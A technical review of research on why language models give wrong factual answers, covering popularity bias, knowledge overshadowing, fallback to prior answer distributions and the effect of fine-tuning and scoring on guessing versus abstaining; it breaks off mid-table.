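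Models show a different bias when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions requiring rough estimates. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. For each tenfold decrease below the crossover, the ratio of the estimate to the true value grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. But this pull toward the middle explained only about 17% of the variation in error from question to question. A sensible guesser would also do this, because moving a very uncertain estimate toward the middle of the plausible range usually brings it closer to the true value.

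### Borrowed numbers that were not borrowed

A wrong answer may clearly match the right answer to another question without having come from it. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits (for pregnant women, infants and parents) in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The questions about each limit differed only in the name of the state. Feng asked each of the 153 questions twice, with no search and essentially no written reasoning.

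Claude gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41%, which was correct in 2018. Iowa's limit is also 41%, but Claude is more likely to have used an out-of-date figure than to have confused the two states. States also publish limits in two ways, with and without a standard allowance of five percentage points, so a number that looks wrong can be the correct limit in its other form.

Feng counted how many answers appeared to come from another state under four scoring rules, including only questions to which the model gave the same number both times:

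| What the rule excludes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: any wrong answer that matches another state counts | 37 | 47 |
| The state's own limit in its other form, or from some earlier years | 16 | 32 |
| The same, for every year from 2018 to 2024 (Feng's main rule) | 10 | 25 |
| Any number in the state's own records | 8 | 15 |

The loosest rule counts three to five times as many borrowed answers as the strictest one, and about two to four times as many as the main rule. Some answers still count as borrowed after every check against the state's own earlier limits. Claude gave Indiana's limit for one group as 218%, which is Kentucky's figure and was never Indiana's in the years Feng checked. GPT-5.6 Sol gave New Mexico's limit for infants as 405%, which is New York's figure.

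Some of these matches could still be coincidences. Each of the three limits takes only 30 to 36 different values across the 51 jurisdictions, so a made-up number has a fair chance of being correct somewhere. Feng therefore tested whether well-learned facts displace others. If they do, the limits a model gets right for their own states should appear more often as wrong answers for other states. Neither model showed a significant effect (p = 0.41 and 0.66). But only 35 limits belonged to a single state, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect and is only weak evidence against displacement.

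In Feng's results, no single value applies to more than 12% of the states, so there is hardly a typical limit for a model to give. The closest thing is a federal threshold, such as 100% or 138% of the poverty level. Both models did worst on the limits for parents, getting 21% and 28% right. For these, each model consistently gave a federal threshold for six states, but gave the state's own outdated limit for 12 (Claude) or 13 (GPT). Their wrong answers about parents were therefore about twice as likely to be outdated as typical.

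This matters for studies like Ni and colleagues' because many facts, unlike a film's director, change over time, and a wrong answer about one may once have been true. Anyone measuring drift in such facts needs a list of everything that was ever true of the subject.

### Adding popular wrong answers to the same question

Multiple-choice questions let researchers change how popular the wrong answers are while keeping the question and the true answer the same, which removes selection altogether. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) did this with four existing question sets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and a program chose three of them, either at random for the baseline version or by most Wikipedia page views for the "popular trap" version, where all three were more popular than the true answer.

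Abdallah and colleagues report that in the trap, 99.8% of models' wrong answers to questions they had already answered correctly without options were more popular than the truth. The figure could hardly have been different, because every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the truth. When the wrong options were random, models picked one of the two more popular options about half the time, as expected by chance.

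The useful comparison is how much accuracy falls when the wrong options become more popular. On one set of questions, the results were:

| Model | Random wrong options | Popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% |

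The small open models did no worse with popular wrong options, and Gemma did better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with no connection to the question may be easy to rule out. But the three larger commercial models lost 6 to 7 points. Since nothing else about the questions changed, these models do seem more likely to choose wrong answers that are popular, at least when offered them. This doesn't show whether they would produce the same answers unprompted.

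Oddly, the effect appears only in the stronger models, possibly because the weaker ones had little knowledge for a popular name to override. They did badly on these questions, which require combining several facts. Gemma also seems to have had trouble with the format itself, since it scored 34% in the trap even on questions it had already answered correctly without options.

More recent models also lean toward famous subjects. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models would mistake a slightly altered version of a public figure's name for the real one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%. The models claimed to know entirely made-up people in only 3% to 20% of cases, so the resemblance to a famous name mattered. A human reader would usually assume a typo too, and would usually be right. But the same tendency could lead a model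 to give an obscure person the biography of someone famous with a similar name.

Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found a bias toward present-day usage when he asked the model GPT-4.1 mini to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. For "Dextrality", which Roget used for right-handedness, the model listed words for skill, such as "adroitness" and "nimble". The 30 entries include 262 words that the 1911 edition marks as already obsolete. The model recovered none of them, but would have recovered about 28 at its rate for other words.

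The words the model added were also about 1.7 times as common in present-day English as the words it missed. Selection matters here too, because the added words were barely more common than the Roget words the model got right. Most of the difference therefore comes from the rarity of the missed words. The missing obsolete words are better evidence, although they show what the model left out more clearly than what it added instead.

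### Which kinds of fact show the lean

How much wrong answers lean toward famous ones may depend on how concentrated the true answers are. Birthplace errors lean clearly toward famous answers. Many basketball players come from the same few big cities, so a model that knows little about a player can still improve its chances by naming one of them. Director errors do not clearly lean this way. Few directors have made more than a tiny fraction of all films, so no name is a good guess for an unknown film. Errors about performers, who may each have several songs in a set, show little or no lean.

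This pattern rests on three kinds of fact, which also differ in other ways. Ni and colleagues point out that the models also had the least knowledge of basketball, and suggest that lack of knowledge strengthens the lean toward popular answers. Their data can't separate this effect from that of the kind of fact. But results from the weaker models hint that lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the lean. Qwen2.5 7B got 79% of the films and 88% of the songs wrong, yet its errors there leaned toward popular answers only slightly, if at all. A better test would compare kinds of fact about the same people.

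Boudourides comes close to this with 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. He scored GPT-4.1 mini from 0 to 1 on each kind of fact, combining how many of its answers were right with how many of the true answers it found. It scored 0.59 for citizenship, 0.14 for place of birth and 0.10 for who had influenced the philosopher. Nineteenth-century philosophers are likely to come from one of a few countries, and their names often indicate which, so a typical guess about citizenship is often correct. The model may therefore be guessing citizenship as much as it guesses birthplaces. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) raises the same concern about religion, which had only eight different answers in its test.

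Where a few answers dominate, the lean should show up both in errors that concentrate on the common answers and in correct answers that the model didn't really know. Where there are thousands of possible answers, popularity is probably the wrong thing to measure. ChatGPT's wrong directors were obscure, but half of them appeared with the film in at least two Wikipedia articles, and half of the wrong performers appeared with the song in at least four. A director chosen at random would almost never share an article with a particular film. By chance, then, close to zero errors would appear with the subject more often than the truth does, while 50% would be more popular than the truth. This makes the 20% to 40% of errors that appeared with the subject more often much more striking than the 40% to 70% that were more popular.

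For the smaller models, by contrast, the median number of articles linking their wrong answers to the film or song was 0 or 1, so many of their errors had no visible connection to the subject. ChatGPT's errors about films look more like Tulsa than Chicago. The model seems to have picked the wrong name from among those associated with the film, such as the producer's.

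## Can a common fact push out a rare one that the model has learned?

ChatGPT may have named the wrong directors because stronger associations displaced the right names, or because it never learned them. Outsiders can't check which, so some researchers train their own models on statements whose frequency they control.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, began this line of work with questions that set two conditions. They asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and it listed Fei-Fei Li, a journalist, and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They call this knowledge overshadowing, because the condition "AI scientist" dominates and the model neglects "female". If $A$ is the dominant condition, $B$ the neglected one and $y$ the answer, then

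$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A),$$

so removing $B$ from the question would hardly change the answer.

OLMo's list is poor evidence that a common fact displaced a rare one. Zhang and colleagues counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's training text and none of female ones, which would mean the model had no rare fact to displace. The count must have missed something, though, since OLMo did name Li. They got better evidence from a GPT-3.5 model, which named Bengio even while noting that he is not female, the fact it needed to exclude him.

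### Training on near-identical statements

In the main study, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on groups of statements that share most of their words but have two different answers, one much more frequent than the other. In one group, five statements about different events give the location as Dubai, while a sixth, about another event, gives Istanbul. All six begin with the same question about where the event took place. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" to the Istanbul prompt.

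The statements count as true only in the sense that nothing in the training data contradicts them. For instance, the Istanbul event is a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London.

Their example from ordinary language is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completes with "Kim Jong Un". The word "singer" should rule him out, but the rest of the prompt fits many more statements about the country's leader.

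To measure the effect, they use two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompts, where it is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives the same answer to the rare prompts, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

$$R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}}.$$

If a model outputs "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai prompts and 45% of the Istanbul prompts, $R$ is 50%. An $R$ of 100% means the distinguishing words make no difference to how often the model outputs "Dubai", and an $R$ of 0% means it never outputs "Dubai" for an Istanbul prompt.

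Zhang and colleagues varied three things:

- **Relative popularity, $P$**, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. They tested ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1.
- **Relative length, $L$**, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In the North Korea prompt, six words are shared and one is distinguishing, so $L = (6+1)/1 = 7$. With "singer of folk songs" in place of "singer", it would be $(6+4)/4 = 2.5$, and the model should overlook the distinguishing part less often.
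- **Model size, $S$**, runs from 160 million parameters, in the smallest model they used from the open Pythia family, to 13 billion, in a Llama model.

They report that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters are fitted slopes, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which each line reaches zero, so each doubling of $P$ should add the same number of percentage points to $R$.

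A line like this can't continue forever, because HR can't exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's rate was already levelling off. It rose from 80.3% at 25:1 to 94.7% at 50:1 and 99.5% at 100:1, so the first doubling added 14 points and the second added 5. Within the range tested, though, lines fitted to models trained on random tokens predicted the rates for models trained on English sentences reasonably well, with an average relative error of 8%.

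The effect of popularity is the most important result on interference. Each group Zhang and colleagues describe has one rare statement, so the model sees it as often at a ratio of 100:1 as at 2:1. Yet the model gives the common answer more often as the number of common statements grows. Rarity alone can't explain that, so the common statements must be interfering with the rare one. They could displace "Istanbul" after the model has learned it, or keep the model from learning it at all.

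The common side of each group is also a pattern rather than a single fact repeated many times. The five Dubai statements describe five different events, but questions about them are worded alike and have the same answer, "Dubai". A model that had learned nothing about the Istanbul event would also answer "Dubai", and that would be a sensible guess, since it is right for five of the six events. In the example of the invented basketball player, this is closer to answering "Chicago" than "Tulsa".

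Zhang and colleagues offer much the same explanation, which they call over-generalization. In the 2024 experiments, they strengthened weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and so discourages a model from memorizing exceptions. Overshadowing increased. They also derive a mathematical limit on a model's error on new statements of the common kind. One term in it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

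where $m$ is the number of common statements and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. More common statements make the term smaller, so the model should learn the common pattern better. But the limit applies only to the common statements. That better learning of the pattern causes more errors on the rare ones is an interpretation, though a plausible one.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

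Both papers conclude that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common patterns. This seems to conflict with the work of Smith and colleagues, who found that larger models recall rarer references and think that interference falls as models grow.

The evidence for the size effect is weaker than the conclusion suggests. These are the 2024 results for the Pythia models on random tokens, as values of $R$:

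| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

Average overshadowing barely changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It rises with model size only at the lower ratios. At 50:1 and 100:1, overshadowing is slightly lower in the largest model than in the smallest.

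The models with 6 or 7 billion parameters have higher averages, from 88.8% to 90.6%. But they come from other families, and Zhang and colleagues updated their weights after every statement, rather than after every 16 as for the smaller models. Phi-2 averaged 88.7%, which is 6.6 points above the largest Pythia, a model of the same size trained with the same batch size. So changing the family at a fixed size made more difference than changing the size within the Pythia family, where averages varied by 4.8 points.

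Using a ratio probably didn't create the size effect. If anything, it inflates $R$ for weak models. A small model that has learned almost nothing might output "Dubai" for 10% of the Dubai prompts and 10% of the Istanbul prompts, which gives it an $R$ of 100% even though most of its errors are answers other than "Dubai". This could be why the smallest Pythia model scores so high at 100:1.

Part of the apparent conflict with Smith and colleagues arises because $R$ doesn't measure how often the model answers a rare prompt correctly. Suppose a small model answers the Istanbul prompts with "Dubai" 40% of the time, "Istanbul" 10% of the time and something random otherwise, while a large model answers "Dubai" 60% of the time and "Istanbul" 30%. If the small model gets 80% of the Dubai prompts right and the large one gets 100%, $R$ rises from 50% to 60%, while recall of the rare fact triples. The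 larger model has replaced random errors with both right answers and typical ones. This can't happen when $R$ is close to 100% in a model that has learned the common statements well, because that model gives the typical answer to almost every rare prompt.

The two papers also mean different things by interference. Smith and colleagues use the term for background noise from every other concept in the model. In overshadowing, interference comes from a few statements that look almost the same as the rare one. Six of the seven words in the North Korea prompt are shared, and adding parameters doesn't change that. A larger model could therefore have less background noise and still confuse near-identical statements.

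Random tokens may put larger models at a disadvantage. In ordinary text, a model can learn what sort of person "singer" describes from the many other sentences that use the word, and larger models presumably learn more from them. Random tokens lack this context, which the English tasks partly restore. The rates were mostly lower on those tasks, but the results can't show the effect of size because they cover only one model from each of five families.

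The training sets are also small. Each English task in the 2025 study has 1,980 statements, with only ten rare ones at each ratio. Zhang and colleagues ran every experiment five times, which shows how much the results vary between runs but not how much they depend on those ten statements.

### What happens as training continues

The dispute over model size looks different when researchers test a model throughout training instead of once. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with the same batch size. Each statement had six random tokens, of which four were the shared part, one was the distinguishing part and one was the answer. After each pass through the data, they tested 500 common prompts and 500 rare ones, using the same ratio as Zhang and colleagues.

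In many of the runs, $R$ climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. Larger models began to overshadow earlier but recovered faster. A single test could therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on when in training it was run. The larger model looks worse early on because it picks up the common pattern first, but it looks better later because it has learned the exceptions while the smaller one still gives the common answer.

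In Huang and colleagues' explanation, nearly all of a model's error at first comes from the common statements, because there are more of them, so most of the adjustment to its weights improves its predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining error, and more of the adjustment goes toward learning them. This explanation fits the measurements, in which the share of error from rare statements rose just as overshadowing began to fall.

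Some of Huang and colleagues' results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. For instance, recovery was *faster* when the ratio of common to rare statements was higher. But Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio also left fewer rare statements to learn. At six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare statements at 5:1 and about 4,300 at 100:1.

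A discrepancy that is harder to explain is that Zhang and colleagues found high overshadowing at the end of training, even though they say they trained their models until they converged. Timing doesn't easily explain this, because their largest models had 16 times as many updates per pass as the smaller ones. The extra updates should have put those models further into recovery, but their overshadowing was still near 100%.

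If Huang and colleagues are right, the usual account of overshadowing needs changing. In their experiments, the model gives the common answer until it has properly learned the rare one. Common statements mostly delay the learning of a rare fact and don't push out one that the model already knows.

The delay could be permanent in practice. Recovery took longer with larger training sets, and even longer when Huang and colleagues used English sentences about invented technology instead of random tokens. They suggest that models trained on trillions of tokens never finish learning many rare facts. This is plausible because these small experiments repeat each rare statement on every pass through the data, while an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a large model's training data.

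Some of the rare facts seemed to be partly stored during recovery. For one prompt about an invented "Shard Relic", a Pythia model gave the common answer a probability of 92% and the start of the rare answer 7%, which ranked it second among all possible tokens. Huang and colleagues then removed many of the model's internal connections, keeping those that best separated the two answers. The rare answer rose to 51% and the common one fell to 2%. This rise is partly a result of the method, because they chose the connections to favor the rare answer. But the rare answer ranked second even before they removed any connections, which is hard to explain if the model had stored nothing about it.

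### Models that know two numbers and ignore them

A simpler task gives better evidence that a model can fail to use what it has learned. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models (1 to 32 billion parameters) to compare two things, for example to pick the longer of two rivers. They also asked for each river's length separately. If a model gives 900 kilometers for one river and 600 for the other, it has the information it needs to pick the longer one.

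When comparing items, the models often made choices that contradicted the numbers they had stated. Choosing the item with the larger stated number would have been right more often than the models' actual choices were, and the smallest models did barely better than chance when comparing directly. The stated numbers look somewhat more accurate than they were, because when a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues' program kept the one closest to the truth. But Lehmann and colleagues also found direct signs of what the models were using instead of the numbers.

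Famous rivers tend to be long, so a model that picks the more famous of two rivers as the longer one may be choosing by length rather than fame. To separate these explanations, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which each of four conditions held exactly half the time: the larger item was more popular, it was mentioned first, it was more strongly associated with words like "longest", and the model's own numerical estimates put the two items in the right order. Every combination of these conditions was equally common, so each could be studied with the others held constant.

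For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the cue is right}}{\text{accuracy when the cue is wrong}}$$

A cue with no influence has a ratio of 1. For popularity, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of all sizes. At 1.25, a model that is right 50% of the time when the less popular item is larger would be right 62.5% of the time when the more popular item is larger. Association with words like "longest" had a smaller effect, with a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.15. The order of the two names, which is arbitrary, had the largest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for one small model. So the models leaned toward the more popular item even with their own knowledge held constant, but only modestly.

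Larger models were better at using their own numbers to make comparisons. In the smallest models, a simple formula based on order, popularity and word association predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their numbers, especially when the two numbers were so far apart that small errors were unlikely to change their order. The 1-billion-parameter models relied on their numbers hardly any more in those cases than in others. Some middle-sized models made worse comparisons than much larger ones, even though their numbers were more accurate.

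Writing out intermediate reasoning raised the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. It didn't make them fully consistent, partly because they sometimes seemed to choose an answer and then produce numbers to justify it.

Lehmann and colleagues started from the most popular items of each kind, so these results are about well-known places and people. They show that a surface cue can override knowledge a model has been shown to have. They don't show that one stored fact displaces a rarer one, or how much worse the problem is for obscure things.

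### Telling interference from a fact never learned

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) explains that research on human memory distinguishes two cases: new learning can overwrite a memory that has not yet stabilized, or several memories can survive and compete when a person tries to recall one. Overshadowing experiments need to separate both from a third possibility, that the model never learned the rare fact.

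The most direct test would be to teach the rare fact first. Researchers could train a model until it reliably answers "Istanbul", then train it on the Dubai statements and ask again. They would train a second copy on the same number of unrelated statements, because any further training can erode what a model learned earlier. If only the copy trained on the Dubai statements stops answering "Istanbul", the common pattern has pushed out a fact the model had learned.

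Researchers could then test whether the model has lost "Istanbul" or still stores it but gives a competing answer. To do this, they would recreate the context in which the model learned the fact, as Calderon and colleagues do in their encoding test. If the model then answers "Istanbul", it still stores the fact. If it doesn't, the new training may have overwritten the fact, or the remaining trace may be too weak for the context to recover.

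Comparing probabilities would help show whether a model has learned a fact that it never gives outright. If it has learned the Istanbul fact, its probability for "Istanbul" should be higher than that of a twin model that saw the same Dubai statements but never the Istanbul one. Without the twin, a researcher can't tell whether the probability comes from the Istanbul statement or from Istanbul being a large city and a likely location for many events.

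Researchers might also check which layers of the model an error arises in. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates errors in the lower layers, where the model has too little information about the subject, from errors in the higher layers, where it fails to extract the right detail. If the model never learned a fact, the error should arise in the lower layers, while interference from a common fact would more likely appear in the higher ones. But the taxonomy lists overshadowing separately from both kinds of error, so this test wouldn't clearly distinguish the two causes.

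Researchers can't run any of these training experiments on a commercial model, because they can see only its answers. Feng's test for displacement among Medicaid limits used only answers and was inconclusive. A simpler check is to ask for the missing fact in another way. If a model that answers "Kim Jong Un" can name a North Korean singer when asked about a particular band, it had learned a correct answer. If it can't name one however the question is worded, it may never have learned one, in which case nothing was displaced.

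## What does a model answer when it has almost nothing stored?

If nothing was displaced, the wrong answer must come from something other than the subject. The way developers train models suggests what that is. Training penalizes a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model can't tell one obscure basketball player from another, so it has to give the same probabilities $p(a)$ for all of them. If a share $q(a)$ of the players come from city $a$, its average penalty is

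$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy of the answers, is the same whatever the model does. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real shares, and it is zero only when they match. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives every city its actual share. Suppose 12% of players come from Chicago, and we count only two possible answers, Chicago and anywhere else. The average penalty is then 0.37 if the model gives Chicago a probability of 12%, 0.56 if it gives 1%, and 0.69 if it gives 50%.

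The same argument applies within any group of players the model can recognize. If it can pick out Polish surnames, it does best by giving those players their own distribution, in which Warsaw has a larger share. This lowers the penalty by $H(A) - H(A \mid C)$, where $A$ is the answer and $C$ is the cue. The difference is never negative, so training favors any cue that carries information about the answer. The model therefore falls back on "Warsaw" for a Polish surname for the same reason it falls back on "Chicago" when it has no cue.

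One complication is that log loss weights each player by how often they are mentioned. For example, a dataset might mention ten stars 1,000 times each, four of them from Chicago, and 1,000 obscure players once each, 50 of them from Chicago. Chicago players would then account for 37% of the mentions but only 5% of the players. A model that gave Chicago a 37% probability for an unknown player would be biased toward it even in its probabilities. But an unrecognized name suggests that the player is obscure, and a model that used this cue would lower its estimate to 5%.

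### A faint memory against a strong expectation

Few facts are either fully stored or completely absent, so a more realistic model mixes a memory with an expectation. Let the memory trace have weight $w$ and point only to the true town, and let $\pi(a)$ be the prior:

$$P(a) = w\,\mathbf{1}[a = \text{true town}] + (1-w)\,\pi(a)$$

Take the invented player Kowalczyk, ignore his surname for now, and suppose the prior gives Chicago 12% and his real home town, Alliance, 0.3%.

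| Weight of the memory, $w$ | Alliance | Chicago | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 12.0% | Chicago |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 11.4% | Chicago |
| 0.10 | 10.3% | 10.8% | Chicago |
| 0.11 | 11.3% | 10.7% | Alliance |
| 0.20 | 20.2% | 9.6% | Alliance |

Alliance comes out ahead when

$$w > \frac{0.12 - 0.003}{1 + 0.12 - 0.003} \approx 0.105.$$

If the model always gives its most probable answer, then below that weight it gives the default answer 100% of the time, even though the expectation for that answer is only 12%. Just above that weight, it always gives the right answer, though its confidence is only about 11%.

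The memory must be stronger when the most common answer is more dominant. For birthdays, where hardly any date is typical, even a very faint memory would be enough. A surname that usually helps predict where a player is from makes the exceptions harder to recall. If 40% of players with Polish surnames came from Warsaw and 0.1% from Alliance, the memory would need a weight of about 0.285 to recover Alliance. A weight of 0.2 would then be enough for a player called Smith but not for one called Kowalczyk.

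Real networks add up scores for each answer, which multiplies the odds instead of mixing probabilities, but this hardly changes the example. For Alliance to overtake Chicago, the trace would have to multiply the odds of Alliance against Chicago by 40, and this would happen at the same probability as before, about 10.7%.

Sampling many answers could reveal a trace that is too weak to change the top answer. With a trace of 0.10, the top answer is still Chicago, but Alliance is 34 times as probable as it is with no trace and would appear in about one in ten samples.

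### Averages first, individuals later

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a very simple network uses the fallback before it learns individual facts. The network is a single layer of a simplified transformer (transformers are the networks behind most language models). Each training example contains a subject, a relation such as "capital" and some irrelevant words. If there are many more subjects than relations, and all facts are equally common, then at one stage of training the network's probabilities are close to the distribution of answers for the relation alone, so when asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country.

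In their experiment, with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the loss stopped falling for a while at log 8, the loss from guessing evenly among a relation's eight possible answers. The proof requires at least 128 subjects in this case, so the stage seems to occur more widely than the theorem guarantees.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same stage in a more realistic network with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six details such as a birthplace and an employer, and compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the entropy of the answers. The network reached this baseline quickly and stayed there for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. It stayed longer when there were more people. During this time, the network was learning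 to use the names. At first it paid more attention to the words that indicate the type of detail, then gradually shifted toward the names.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the network on people it had never seen, for whom it could do no better than the baseline. Once it began to learn about the people in its training data, it stopped answering with the general distribution for unseen people and started producing specific wrong details with too much confidence, though less than it had for people in the training data. So a network that has learned many individuals may treat an unknown name as if it carried information. This may be because the new name overlaps with names it has learned, which leads it to reuse parts of their details. Such errors would look like Elko, with no visible reason behind them, and would not have to follow a typical pattern.

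### When the input is unfamiliar

Evidence that trained networks fall back on an average first came mostly from image recognition. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as handwritten digits rotated further and further from upright. The predictions tended to move toward the best constant answer, which is the single output that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this is the overall distribution of labels, as in the derivation above.

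Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and then adds fixed constants. Unfamiliar inputs matched the weights less well, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the constants dominated the output. When they calculated what the networks would output with no signal near the final layer, the result was close to the best constant answer.

The pattern has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that it failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that it also fails for networks with unbounded outputs and few inputs. One trained to compute $x^2$ for values between −3 and 3 returned about 1,100 for $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000. A classifier's outputs can't grow like this because its probabilities must add up to one,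 and layers that rescale the signal also keep it within bounds. Language models have both features. These make a return to the average possible but don't guarantee it, because a model with bounded probabilities can still be nearly certain of one answer. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant is in some ways the more dangerous failure, because it arouses less suspicion than an absurd number.

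A rare name in an ordinary question is also much less of a departure from familiar input than a rotated digit, because most of the question is still familiar. Even when the name contributes little, wording such as "was born in" still indicates that the answer should be a city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some direct evidence for this. It separates errors that draw on associations with the subject from errors that don't. The second kind occurred with weaker internal representations of the subject, and in Llama 3 8B it was more common for subjects with few Wikipedia page views. Errors based on associations occurred mainly with popular subjects. In the basketball example, answers like Tulsa should therefore be more common for well-known players, and answers like Chicago for obscure ones.

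### Later training can replace the default

After a model has learned from general text, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of example questions and responses. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether this stage determines the model's fallback, the answer it gives when it has almost nothing stored. They first measured how well Llama 2 7B could already answer each question, and called the questions it answered badly "unfamiliar".

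In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the letters attached to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the model favored the right letter when the question was familiar, but its probabilities moved toward 50% B and 50% C as questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned with all four letters equally common for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, moved toward 25% each.

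The familiar and unfamiliar examples had different distributions, and the model's fallback answers followed the distribution of the unfamiliar ones. A model can therefore use its own lack of knowledge as a cue. In the problem of the ten stars, it would need to do this to predict Chicago 5% of the time for obscure players instead of 37%. It is still unclear whether models learn to do this from ordinary text, where the contrast is less stark.

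A model can also default to declining to answer. Kang and colleagues next used trivia questions and labeled the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". The model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels to questions at random, how often the model said it no longer depended on familiarity.

They got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. With probability $p$ of being right, the average score for answering is

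$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

Choosing randomly among four letters scores −1.75 on average. When the model lost 3 points for declining to answer, the same as for a wrong answer, guessing was better, and the model guessed. When there was no penalty for declining, answering was worthwhile only if $p$, the probability of being correct, was above 0.6, and the model declined unfamiliar questions.

Scoring of this kind also changes the best blind guess from the whole distribution of answers, which is best under log loss, to the single most common answer. For an unknown player, always saying Chicago scores 5 × 0.12 − 3 = −2.4 on average, and any mixture with less common cities scores lower. If declining scores the same as an error, enough training should push the model's probability for Chicago from 12% toward 100%. Sampling many answers would then no longer reveal the original spread. Kang and colleagues'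 multiple-choice test couldn't show this effect because no letter was a better guess than another, but it could matter for chat models trained under grading that gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented subjects are a convenient way to test what a model falls back on, because it can't have stored anything about them. They also seem to be a fair stand-in for rare subjects, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave in much the same way with nonexistent concepts as with rare ones.

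Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 3,000 questions about made-up people, companies, buildings and stars. The share of questions for which a model invented an answer depended heavily on the instructions:

| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
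| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

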